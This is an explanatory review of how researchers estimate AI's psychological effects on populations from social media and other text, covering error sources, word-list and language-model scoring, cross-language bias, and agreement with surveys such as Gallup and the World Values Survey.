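# Measuring the psychological effects of AI on populations from digital text

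## What is measured, and how a text index can go wrong

Researchers measure the psychological effects of AI from digital text by collecting what people write in ordinary life (social media posts, journal entries, messages to a chatbot), scoring it for signs of happiness or distress, and using the scores to judge whether the spread of AI leaves whole populations better or worse off. In 2010, before today's chatbots existed, a researcher built a well-being index by counting emotional words in the posts of 100 million Facebook users. *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures* (Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023) describes this early work and the history that followed. Measuring the effect of AI is a newer and harder problem, because it requires showing what caused a change in the scores.

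Surveys are the standard way to find out how people are doing, but they are slow. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compared Twitter posts with the World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries every few years. Between 2012 and 2023, the two sources could be matched in only 42 country-years, spread over 30 countries. Those country-years contained about 277 million tweets. Posts accumulate daily and cost little to collect. Kjell and colleagues also describe them as "banked", meaning that a researcher can go back and construct a baseline for a time before anyone thought to ask. This matters for AI because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and it is too late to run new surveys of how people felt before then.

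### Kinds of text and kinds of well-being

A digital text trace is text that people produce in daily life and leave in digital form. Unlike a survey answer, it is not a response to a researcher's question, as Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) explain in *TED-On*, their catalogue of the errors in such data. People who do not know they are being studied have no reason to please an interviewer, but the researcher has to work out what a given text is evidence of.

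Who a text is written for, and why, depends on its source. A public post has an audience, and its writer may want to amuse, complain or look good. A journal entry has no reader, or only the researcher who asked for it. People mostly write to a chatbot because they want something done. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. For any of these sources, researchers make a text index by scoring many texts from a group over a given period and averaging the scores.

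"Well-being" also covers several things. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, advises statistics offices on how to ask about it. Its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) separates life evaluation (how people judge their lives on reflection), affect (the good and bad feelings they have at a particular time) and eudaimonia (whether life seems worthwhile and has meaning). A person can score differently on each. The parent of a newborn, for example, may be tired and tearful all week and still rate life at nine out of ten. Loneliness and depression are related to these concepts but distinct from them. The OECD places social connections under a broader heading, and it separates screening for mental illness from affect. The screening questions cover the past two or four weeks, while the affect questions cover a day or less. Much of the research on AI concerns loneliness or depression,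 so comparing studies requires checking which concept each one measured.

### Validity, and what surveys can check

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Sen and colleagues use presidential approval as an example. Pollsters ask whether the president is doing the job well, but someone who tweets warmly about the president may be thinking of the president's family. Researchers look for convergent validity, meaning the measure correlates with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity, meaning it does not simply pick up something else.

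Researchers usually check a text index's convergent validity against a survey benchmark, meaning answers to well-being questions from a designed sample. Agreement among the index's own parts is a poor substitute. Iacus and colleagues used an index built by language models that classified about ten billion tweets. Across 30 countries, its scores for happiness, life satisfaction, inner peace, depression and anxiety were very strongly correlated, with the last two running opposite to the others. Yet their common factor correlated only .25 with the matching factor from the World Values Survey (confidence interval −.08 to .58). Since the same kind of model scored the same stream of posts, a shared bias would also make the scores correlate strongly. The low correlation with the survey does not by itself show that the index is invalid, because 30 countries is a small sample and the survey factor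 included people's sense of control over their lives but left out depression and anxiety.

Mismatches between what a text index scores and what it is checked against are common. Kjell and colleagues discuss six studies that estimated the well-being of places from Twitter. All six scored emotion, but five checked the result against life satisfaction. This is largely because life satisfaction data are more available. Close to 90% of OECD members ask about life satisfaction in nationally representative surveys, while practice on affect and eudaimonia still varies. The mismatch matters less when researchers average over regions, because emotion and life satisfaction then correlate moderately to highly.

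The benchmark surveys have errors too. The OECD recommends at least 2,000 respondents and preferably 5,000, surveying at least once a year, and using a scale from 0 to 10 for most questions. Even then, people tend to give lower answers on the web than by telephone or face to face, though the difference may be small and some researchers found none that was statistically significant. A statistics office that moves its interviews online may therefore record a fall in satisfaction even if nobody became less satisfied.

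### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Someone who claims that AI makes people unhappier could mean the average state of AI users, the effect of AI on its users, or the effect on a whole population.

The average psychological state of AI users describes those users but doesn't establish how AI affects them. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports a survey of 20,847 adults, in which 10.3% used generative AI daily and their odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher. That association would appear whether AI made people depressed or depressed people were more inclined to turn to AI.

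The effect of AI on its users is the difference between their well-being and what it would have been without AI. Researchers can't observe that counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, and random assignment is the cleanest way. Zhao and colleagues assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and a browser extension blocked the services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, while emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly. The study has weaknesses. Before the final survey, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. The researchers also admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. Taken at face value, the results show how much the choice of construct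 matters, because even a perfect index of emotional tone, applied to these people's writing, might have shown no effect.

AI's effect on a whole population includes its effect on people who never use a chatbot. AI can reach them through their work, their relationships and what they read. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines such a non-user as someone who does not operate the assistant but becomes implicated through information about them, sensing in a shared space, or the assistant's outputs and actions. In the deactivation experiment, some participants who gave up AI began asking friends, relatives and colleagues the questions they would otherwise have typed. This may mean that people who use AI normally ask those around them fewer questions, whether or not those around them use AI too.

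Statisticians call this interference: one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. Following *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), the direct effect is what a person's own treatment does to that person, and the indirect effect is what it does to others. The definitions in *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) make the total effect the sum of the two. For AI, let p be the share of people who use it. Let D be the average effect on users of their own use, while everyone else carries on as now, and let S be the average effect on everybody, users and non-users alike, of living among those who use it. Then

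population effect = p × D + S

Suppose half the population uses AI and each user loses 0.1 points of well-being as a result, which lowers the population average by 0.05. If S is −0.1, the total loss is 0.15, three times as large. If S is +0.1, the population gains 0.05, even though each user would be better off quitting. A deactivation experiment estimates D but not S, because both of its groups still live among people who use AI.

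Social media offers the best evidence so far that S can matter. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with college students and found that TikTok and Instagram raised welfare by the standard economic measure but lowered it once they counted the costs to non-users. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, point out that teenagers now spend less time together in person, which affects even those without accounts. They argue one side, calling their essay "the case for the prosecution", but they distinguish whether a product is safe for its users from whether it caused a historical trend, and they concede that experiments run today cannot settle the second question alone. D can also change. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), internet use is beneficial where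 few of a person's peers are on social media and increasingly harmful as more of them join. It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI.

### The four gaps

A text index gives none of these numbers directly. At best, it estimates how well a population is doing on average at a given time, and even that estimate can be wrong.

Call the text index I and the population's true average well-being W, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Three other averages lie between them. H is the average score of the human-written texts alone. E is the well-being those texts really express, as a perfect reader would judge it. F is what their writers feel, with each writer counted as often as the index counts them. ("Feel" stands here for whichever kind of well-being the index is meant to capture.) Then

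I − W = (I − H) + (H − E) + (E − F) + (F − W)

The middle terms cancel, so the equation is true by arithmetic and needs no assumption about psychology. It is useful because each bracket represents a separate source of error.

I − H is the machine text gap. It equals the machine text share (the fraction of the collection that AI models wrote or substantially rewrote) multiplied by the difference between the average machine score and the average human score. If human texts average 6.0 and machine texts 7.0, a machine share of 10% raises the index by 0.1 and a share of 30% raises it by 0.3. Posts that a person drafts and a model rewrites are harder to handle because they still reflect a person's feelings. Discarding them also removes the people who wrote them from the sample, so part of the error returns as selection bias.

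H − E is scoring error. A method that counts happy words will misread "I am in great sorrow", an example from Kjell and colleagues, and even better methods misread sarcasm. Random mistakes in both directions average out over millions of texts, but a consistent bias in one direction remains however many texts there are. Raw scores must also be converted to points out of ten, and a bad conversion adds to the scoring error.

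E − F is the expression gap, the difference between what writers feel and what they put into text. People present themselves as happier than they feel when they have an audience, or complain only where complaints are welcome. Platforms also contribute to the gap. Sen and colleagues note that a site with only a "like" button may discourage users from posting opinions they expect to be unpopular.

The gap F − W comes from selection, meaning that the people whose text is collected differ from the population. Twitter users, for example, tend to be younger and better educated than Americans in general. The gap is zero only if how much people write is unrelated to how they feel. Collecting more posts from the same kind of people does not reduce it.

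Sen and colleagues sort errors into measurement and representation. Scoring error and the expression gap are measurement errors, and selection is a representation error. They treat bots and company accounts as a representation problem because these accounts correspond to nobody in the population. That made sense in 2019, but real people's accounts now also contain text written by models, which is a good reason to give machine text its own term.

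### Gaps that stay put and gaps that move

A gap does no harm to a trend as long as it stays the same size. If the index always runs 0.3 too high, it still rises and falls by the right amounts. Between two dates, the change in the index equals the change in well-being plus the change in the sum of the gaps, and only that last part misleads. Here is an invented case in which well-being does not move at all:

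| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True well-being (W) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Machine text | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Scoring error | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Expression gap | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Selection | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Sum of the gaps | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Text index (I) | 6.3 | 6.1 |

The index fell by 0.2 as people became a little franker online, some contented users left, and a few cheerful machine-written posts appeared. If answers to a well-being question have a standard deviation of two points, this fall is a tenth of a standard deviation, the size of the loneliness effect in the deactivation experiment. Changes of this kind can also hide a real fall in well-being when they push the index up.

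Google Flu Trends is an example of this from outside psychology. The project estimated flu levels from people's searches and could detect an outbreak up to a week before the US health authorities. In 2013 its estimates were nearly double the official ones. The relation between searching and being ill had changed, and, as Kjell and colleagues explain, the project could not distinguish people who searched because they were ill from people who searched because they were worried about bird flu.

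Kjell and colleagues are more optimistic about measuring well-being. They argue that modern methods can handle the biases, because machine learning estimates correlate above .60 with survey results in places left out of the training data. That is good evidence about differences between places but weaker evidence about trends, since an error shared by every county doesn't affect the correlation across counties and can still change from year to year. They acknowledge that the methods are only now becoming mature enough to give stable estimates over time. Comparing an index with surveys helps but doesn't settle the question, because the two may agree by sharing the same errors, such as missing the same people.

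The gap between a text index and well-being can change because of platform drift, which is a change in a platform's users, rules, features or data access that shifts the index while well-being stays the same. AI can also change the gap, and this is harder to handle because AI is the thing under study. Suppose people who used to post about a bad week on a forum start telling a chatbot instead. The forum would become more cheerful as AI use spreads, even if nobody felt better. Comparing AI users with non-users removes such shifts only if the gap changes equally in both groups. That may not hold, because heavy AI users are the most likely to let a model write their posts.

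## How text is turned into a well-being score

Every text index starts with a rule for turning a piece of writing into a number. The choice of rule matters because two rules can score the same words in opposite directions. A friend would read this invented post as a complaint: "lol love it when my boss cancels my day off again this week. good times".

### Counting and rating words

The oldest method uses only a list of words. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program widely used in psychology, sorts words into more than 90 categories, such as pronouns and positive emotion. It reports the percentage of a text's words that fall into each category, as *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives* explains. The invented post scores 20% for positive emotion because three of its fifteen words ("lol", "love" and "good") are on the positive emotion list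 in LIWC's 2015 version. According to Kjell and colleagues, the creator of the 2010 Facebook index put the percentages of positive and negative words on a common scale and took the difference.

LabMT (Language Assessment by Mechanical Turk) gives each word a rating instead. Its makers merged the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four sources (Google Books, song lyrics, the New York Times and Twitter), which left about 10,000 words. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then rated each word from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). The score of a text is the average rating of its words, counting each word as often as it appears:

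score = sum of (rating × count) ÷ sum of counts

*The Geography of Happiness* (Mitchell, Frank and colleagues, 2013) leaves out words rated near the middle of the scale, such as "the", because they pull the average toward the middle. Suppose a post contains "love", rated 8, and "lol" and "good", each rated 7, and the rest of its words are neutral. Its score is (8 + 7 + 7) ÷ 3, or 7.3 out of 9. ANEW (Affective Norms for English Words) works the same way with 1,034 words.

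Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that LabMT ignores context and may misjudge a short text. They compare it to temperature, which can't be measured from a few particles but can be from the average of a great many. But averaging doesn't remove errors that mostly go in the same direction. In their map of 2011 tweets, Mexican cities looked far sadder than US cities because LabMT scored the neutral Spanish words "con" (with) and "sin" (without) as negative English words. Small errors can also change how places rank, because their averages are close together. Of 373 US urban areas, the happiest (Napa, California) scored 6.26 and the saddest (Beaumont, Texas) scored 5.83.

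### Learning from examples

A trained model replaces the fixed list with weights learned from examples. Researchers convert each example into language features, such as how often each word or phrase occurs, and a program finds the weights that best predict the known answers. In the simplest case,

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where x₁ is the frequency of one feature and b₁ is its weight. A weight can be negative even for a pleasant word, if that word mostly turns up in unhappy examples.

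What the model learns depends on where the answers come from. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared four word lists with four models trained on different kinds of answers. Two of the models learned from sentences that people had rated for emotion, including Swiss Chocolate, which labels text as positive, neutral or negative. If its training sentences included enough complaints beginning "love it when", Swiss Chocolate could label the invented post negative.

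Another model was trained on data from Facebook users who had shared their posts and answered the Cantril Ladder, a survey question that asks people to rate their life from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible). A model like this needs a lot of writing from each person. Bonner, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text*, excluded anyone who had written fewer than 500 words.

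The remaining model learned to predict a county's average survey answer from the average language of its Twitter users. It would probably score the invented post as a sign of low well-being because "lol" and "love" are more common in less happy counties. The cancelled day off might not affect the score.

### Asking a language model

A researcher can use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, without supplying training examples. The researcher writes a prompt containing a definition, a scale and the post, and asks for a label or a number. Asked how happy the writer sounds from 0 to 10, a current model would very probably recognise the sarcasm and give a score of about 2.

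The definition determines which kind of well-being the number describes. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025) used a LLaMA-family model, further trained for the task, to label tweets low, medium or high on life satisfaction and, separately, on happiness. These labels are part of a larger dataset, the Human Flourishing Geographic Index. In tweets labelled high on life satisfaction, the writer typically judged their life as a whole favourably, while joy at a single event could count as high happiness. By these definitions, the invented post is low on happiness, but a careful reader would not rate its life satisfaction because the writer does not judge their life as a whole.

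### From posts to people to places

The simplest way to score a place is to average the scores of all its posts, but this gives the most influence to the people who post the most. Suppose one person in a town writes eight posts that average 8 out of 10, and two others write one post each, both scoring 5. The average post scores 7.4. If researchers first average each person's posts and then average the three people, the town scores 6.0.

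Averaging by person also limits the influence of automated accounts, because each account counts once however much it posts. Kjell and colleagues describe a comparison on 27 health outcomes, such as obesity and days of poor mental health, in which averaging by person raised the average correlation between predictions and official figures from .59 to .63. The same line of research found that stable county estimates need at least 30 tweets per person and 100 people per county.

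Researchers can then weight people so that the sample resembles the population (post-stratification). If people under 30 make up half of a county's Twitter users but a quarter of its residents, each of them counts half as much. To build an index over time, researchers repeat these steps for each month or year. The sample usually contains different people each period, so part of any change in the index may come from who posted. Following the same accounts throughout avoids this problem, but it is harder and leaves less data for each place and month.

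### A test on 1,208 counties

Jaidka and colleagues tested both the word lists and the trained models on the same data. They used over a billion tweets with location information, posted by 5.73 million users from 2009 to 2015. For comparison, they used 1.73 million responses from the same years to the Gallup-Sharecare Well-Being Index, a telephone survey of Americans. Across the 1,208 counties with at least 300 Gallup respondents and enough tweets, they correlated the text scores with the survey averages for life satisfaction, happiness, worry and sadness.

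Some popular word lists correlated with well-being in the wrong direction. Counties whose tweets contained more of LIWC's positive emotion words were less satisfied with life (a correlation of −0.21), and LabMT's correlation was even more negative (−0.27). ANEW's was also in the wrong direction. The correlations were in the expected direction for LIWC's negative emotion list, for a list of less ambiguous words based on PERMA (a theory of well-being that includes positive emotion and relationships), and for all four trained models. The models trained on the counties' own Gallup answers did best, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64, but they had an advantage because they were tested against the same survey they were trained on. No method predicted worry well.

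A few very common words caused much of the error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive emotion words that LIWC counted, and all three were more common in less happy counties. People use "lol" for irony, flirting and sympathy as well as amusement. Some words on the negative list, such as "frustrating", "embarrassing" and "dangerous", were more common in happier counties. Jaidka and colleagues think the people who used these words were probably older and better educated.

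These habits differ by region and class. The misleading positive words were most frequent in the South and Southeast, but region can't be the whole explanation, because the results held when the researchers compared counties only within the same state. Income and education matter more. An index of income and education correlated −0.40 with LIWC positive emotion and −0.43 with LabMT. When the researchers held both constant, some of the misleading correlations became too small to distinguish from zero.

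Removing the most misleading words helped. The table shows correlations with county happiness, which should be positive:

| Word list | Words removed | Full list | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC positive emotion | 3 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| LabMT | 15 | −0.07 | 0.16 |

This confirms that the misleading words distorted the scores, but removing them does little to solve the problem. The corrected correlations are still weak, and the researchers found the words in the same counties they then used to show the improvement. Other words might be misleading in another country or decade, and finding them would require a survey.

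Class also complicates the success of the trained models. Life satisfaction correlated 0.59 with the index of income and education, and controlling for the two shrank most of the links between language and well-being. Some trained models still predicted part of the variation in happiness. Jaidka and colleagues note that better-off people mention "taxes" and "mortgages" more often, so a trained model treats these words as signs of well-being. That works for comparing counties in a given year, but it could distort an index over time. If interest rates jump and more people complain about mortgages, the model's estimate of well-being could rise.

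Gallup's respondents were older and wealthier than average, while the Twitter users were younger and more urban. Jaidka and colleagues weighted both groups to match the census on age, gender, income and education, and the correlations stayed within 0.10 of the original ones. The weights for Twitter users are rougher than those a survey can use, because these traits were guessed from each user's language.

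The other check, in 373 counties with enough data, found much the same pattern in 2012–2013 as in 2015–2016. Models trained on the earlier period predicted well-being in the later one with only a small loss of accuracy, so the relation between language and well-being was fairly stable over those few years. Like other comparisons between places, this is weaker evidence about trends, because counties with high well-being in one year mostly still have it three years later. A model can therefore predict the later ranking without detecting whether people's lives got better or worse.

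### From counties to single people

The correlations were much weaker for individuals. Jaidka and colleagues also studied 2,321 Facebook users who had answered the same survey questions and written at least 100 posts each. LIWC positive emotion had a correlation of only 0.04 with their well-being, LabMT's correlation still wasn't in the expected direction, and the trained models' correlations were below 0.25.

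Bonner and colleagues found something similar in a spring 2020 survey of 2,644 Facebook users in the United States who worked full-time. Models using only language predicted people's answers about happiness with a correlation of up to .27, and about meaning in life up to .29. Models using only age, gender, income and education reached .23 and .26. Adding language to these demographic models did not improve either prediction by a statistically significant amount, but it slightly improved predictions of psychological richness, meaning a life full of varied and interesting experiences.

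Averaging is part of the reason. One person's posts depend on mood, habit and what happened that day, but much of this variation cancels out across hundreds of people. The county average mostly reflects what residents share, which includes their well-being but also their incomes and way of talking. A good county-level correlation therefore doesn't show that the score is reliable for a single person or a small group, such as the heavy AI users in one town.

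Word lists perform less poorly when people describe their own feelings than they do on Twitter, where people use the same words for many other purposes. In *The words of our inner worlds*, LIWC emotion scores for people's accounts of their wandering thoughts and dreams tracked their own ratings of how they felt in those episodes.

### How well language models agree with people

Language models can read a word in context, which removes the most obvious weakness of word lists. Human raters disagree with one another, which limits how closely any model can match their ratings, so a model's accuracy should be judged against that limit. According to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), the highest possible correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the averaged human ratings have a reliability of 0.8, even a perfectly consistent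 model can reach a correlation of only √0.8, or about 0.89.

Models are close to that limit on single words. The same guide describes a study in which models rated English words for pleasantness and excitement, and their ratings correlated above 0.9 with new human ratings. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) found that GPT-4o's ratings of emotional images correlated with human ratings at 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.81 for excitement, with similar results for the words in ANEW. When the researchers ran the model twenty times as if each run were a different participant, its answers varied less than people's did, so repeated runs of one model understate how much human readers would disagree.

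Whole sentences are harder to score. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash and six people rated nine emotions in 450 utterances. Agreement between the model and the people averaged 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was highest for disgust, enjoyment and anger, at about 0.80, and lowest for depression, at 0.66.

All these raters judged what a text expresses, which may not be what its writer felt. A competition in 2026 tested models against writers' ratings of their own mood. Over several years, American service workers had written short essays or lists of feeling words, each time rating how pleasant their mood was and how energetic they felt. In *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a set of rated examples and asked it to infer the mood behind other texts.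 Its answers correlated 0.67 with the writers' ratings of pleasantness and 0.55 with their ratings of energy. A model of the older kind, trained on the workers' ratings with text features from BERT (a language model from 2018), reached correlations of 0.56 and 0.30.

The system of Hryhoryeva and colleagues ranked first overall, but a correlation of 0.67 means that it accounted for less than half of the variation in how the writers felt. The rest is probably a mixture of scoring error and the expression gap. In early trials, the researchers noticed that the models tended to choose overly strong ratings, so they told the model to pick the weakest rating the text supported, the kind of instruction that can shift the average of an entire index.

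### Errors across languages

An index that compares countries, or covers a country with several languages, needs scores that mean the same thing in each language. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which teams predicted how strongly readers would see six emotions in short texts. For some of the competition's languages, the table gives the correlation with human ratings for the best team and for the organisers' baseline, a smaller language model trained on the same examples.

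| Language | Best team | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Amharic | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| English | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Hausa | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Chinese | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Ukrainian | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The Amharic result is surprisingly good. The winning team trained a multilingual model on the Amharic examples, which worked much better than prompting a general-purpose model. *Enhancing Multi-Label Emotion Analysis and Corresponding Intensities for Ethiopian Languages* (2025) reports that large language models scored below 50% on every Ethiopian language tested and often answered "no emotion". An index built that way would make Ethiopians look calm when the model had failed to detect their emotions. Widely spoken languages can be hard too. In *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), GPT-4o identified one of the two emotions that people most often reported in 76% of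 English cases but only 58% of Chinese and 61% of Swahili cases. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps, but a researcher would need human ratings in each language to know.

The same content can get different scores in different languages. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment*, ran four trained sentiment models on 7,350 Bengali sentences and their English translations. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 28.7% of pairs had one version classified as positive and the other as negative. On average, one model scored the English versions 0.11 higher on a scale from −1 to 1, and another scored the Bengali versions higher. If Bangladeshis began posting more in English, an index using either model would drift even if their feelings stayed the same.

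### Changing the rater

Language models go out of date quickly, so anyone running an index for several years will probably want to replace the model that rates the text. A newer model may be more accurate. When Hryhoryeva and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, with GPT-5 and kept the rest of the set-up, the correlation with writers' pleasantness ratings rose from 0.63 to 0.67 on their development data. But even a more accurate model can make new scores incomparable with earlier ones, and two equally accurate models can make opposite mistakes. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) examines models that lean towards lenient labels and models that lean towards neutral ones, and warns that switching between them mid-project could reverse a study's conclusion.

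How much scores change when the model or method changes depends on the concept. In *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse in climate-change campaigns on X* (2026), two models labelled the same 451 English posts under the same instructions. Their agreement was 0.81 on happiness, 0.52 on distress and 0.32 on hope, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Switching from a word list to a language model can change scores even more. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, language model scores for people's daily accounts of stress correlated with scores from the LIWC word list at 0.63 for positive emotion, 0.38 for negative emotion and 0.08 for anxiety. Two anxiety indexes built from the same posts with these different methods could therefore give unrelated results.

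The prompt also affects the score. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three models label the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts. Changing the definition always altered more labels, on average, than rewording it. It is reassuring that the models responded to the definition and not only to their prior idea of the concept, but this also means that two researchers with different but reasonable definitions of loneliness would get different indexes. Even so, *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports substantial variation between prompts with the same meaning, and *BRIGHTER* (2025), which covers emotion in 28 languages, found that results depended heavily on the wording and language of the prompt.

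Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, collected 13 million labels, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models of the time led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. The error rate approached 70% for results near the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is worrying for research on AI and well-being, where effects are small, like the 0.10 standard deviations in the deactivation experiment.

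They also found that prompt design explained less than 1% of the variation in this risk. This can be consistent with the studies of prompt wording, because rewording a prompt changes many labels but no style of prompt is reliably safer than another. Researchers therefore can't solve the problem by writing a better prompt. Human checks helped more. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. However, a study with so few labels will often miss a small real effect.

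The practical way to keep a long-running index consistent is to store the original posts and rescore all of them whenever the model or the prompt changes. Suppose the old model gives the posts of 2025 an average of 5.8 and the new one gives the same posts 6.1. Without rescoring, the index would rise by 0.3 in the month of the switch even if well-being had not changed. Rescoring removes that jump, but the new model may still misread slang from 2020 and 2026 in different ways, or misjudge posts that other models wrote.

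## How well text scores agree with surveys

Rescoring old posts keeps an index consistent with itself, but its scores can still be consistently too high or too low. Researchers therefore also need to compare their scores with a measure outside the posts, usually a survey. Iacus and colleagues use "coherence" for agreement among several scores from the same posts, and "correspondence" for agreement between those scores and a separate measure.

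Text scores can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, because one mistake can distort all of them. If a language model misreads a country's jokes as contentment, the happiness score rises and the depression score falls, so the two remain consistent. A survey can reveal the mistake because its answers don't depend on the jokes.

### Tweets and surveys across countries

The Human Flourishing Geographic Index, which Iacus and colleagues tested, is based on a Harvard research programme's idea of well-being, which includes health, meaning, character, relationships and financial stability as well as happiness. The index combines the ten billion classified tweets, all with known locations, into 32 yearly indicators for 61 countries from 2011 to 2023, each on a scale from −1 to +1. Each indicator uses only the tweets that the models classified as relevant to it, so a post about football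 shouldn't affect the score for belief in God.

Iacus and colleagues compared tweets and surveys in three areas: mental well-being, religion and physical health. In each area they estimated one latent factor from the tweets and another from the survey. A latent factor is a hidden quantity that a statistical model infers from what several indicators have in common:

indicator = loading × factor + remainder

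When all the quantities are standardised, the loading is between −1 and 1 and shows how closely the indicator follows the factor. Under the model, the correlation between two indicators of the same factor equals the product of their loadings.

The tweet indicators of mental well-being, averaged by country, followed their factor almost perfectly. The loadings were 0.99 for happiness, 0.95 for life satisfaction, 0.92 for inner peace, −0.98 for anxiety and −1.00 (to two decimals) for depression. In the World Values Survey, they were 0.96 for life satisfaction, 0.73 for a sense of choice and control, and 0.68 for happiness. Multiplying the loadings gives a correlation between happiness and life satisfaction across countries of about 0.94 in the tweets but only 0.65 in the survey, so survey answers distinguish the two much more than tweet scores do.

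The depression score is nearly the happiness score with its sign reversed, so such an index would be a poor tool for studying AI if AI affects one aspect of well-being but not another. In the deactivation experiment, for example, loneliness changed but mood did not.

The table gives the correlations between the tweet factor and the survey factor, with 95% confidence intervals. Iacus and colleagues calculated each correlation twice, once with a single average per country and once with each matched country-year as a separate data point.

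| Area | Survey | Country averages | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental well-being | World Values Survey | 0.25 (−0.08 to 0.58), 30 countries | 0.25 (−0.02 to 0.53), 42 country-years |
| Religion | World Values Survey | 0.58 (0.39 to 0.77), 30 countries | 0.55 (0.38 to 0.72), 42 country-years |
| Physical health | European Social Survey | 0.50 (0.09 to 0.91), 32 countries | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.45), 221 country-years |

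The religion result is the most solid, staying between 0.52 and 0.65 whichever country the researchers left out. However, its model first produced impossible negative variances for two indicators, which the researchers fixed at zero, and the model for country averages still fitted badly by one standard measure. The health result is fragile. With only two indicators per source, the researchers had to assume that the loadings within each source were equal, and the country-year model broke down without that assumption. Leaving out a single country changed whether the country-year correlation was statistically significant in 10 of 32 cases.

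For mental well-being, the correlation between tweet scores and survey answers ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 when one country at a time was left out, and dropping Greece changed it most. Greek tweets were unusually cheerful, but Greeks' survey answers were below average. In Iran and Turkey, the tweets were gloomy and the survey answers were close to average. Iacus and colleagues can't explain these mismatches, but Iran blocks Twitter, and people who get around the block may be more discontented than other Iranians.

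They suggest that tweets and surveys agree more when their indicators match more closely. For example, both sources cover belief in an afterlife, while the survey had no questions comparable to the tweet scores for depression and anxiety. They acknowledge that three areas are too few to establish this. Closer matching can't be the whole explanation, because both sources also measure happiness and life satisfaction, and the survey's mental well-being factor is mostly life satisfaction. Another possible explanation is that countries differ so much in religion that even a crude measure would rank Morocco above Japan, whereas differences in well-being are harder to detect.

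### Weekly scores for US counties

*Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) estimated weekly depression and anxiety for US counties. It started with 2.7 billion posts from 2019 and 2020. Removing retweets, duplicates, posts with links and posts not in English left about a billion posts by 2.2 million people.

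They scored each person's posts for each week with a weighted word list from an earlier model trained on Facebook users. Because people write differently on Twitter, they dropped the words whose use differed most between the two sites and retrained the weights using the remaining 5,469. They then averaged the scores of the people in each county, giving more weight to groups underrepresented on Twitter, and subtracted the 2019 scores from the 2020 scores to remove seasonal patterns. They included only people who posted at least three times in a week and counties with at least 200 such people.

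The threshold of 200 comes from splitting a county's users at random into two halves and comparing the halves' averages. With 200 people the reliability was 0.9, on a scale where 1 means no difference, and with 50 it was 0.8. Surveys rarely have that many people in one county. *Inferring Effects of Major Events through Discontinuity Forecasting of Population Anxiety* (2025) reports that Gallup's panel survey during the pandemic averaged 8.75 answers per county per week. High reliability doesn't rule out bias, because if everyone in a county hides their worries online, the two halves' averages will still match.

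The comparison with Gallup covered 22 weeks of 2020. Weekly national anxiety scores correlated 0.67 with the worry people reported, and depression scores correlated 0.34 with reported sadness. The usual formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.85 for anxiety and −0.1 to 0.7 for depression, so the depression result is compatible with almost no agreement. Both intervals should be wider, because neighbouring weeks resemble each other and so provide less information than 22 independent observations.

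Agreement was weaker for individual counties than for the nation. Mangalik and colleagues suggest that county scores pick up local conditions that national trends miss. Noise in the small Gallup samples would also lower agreement, even if the text scores were perfect.

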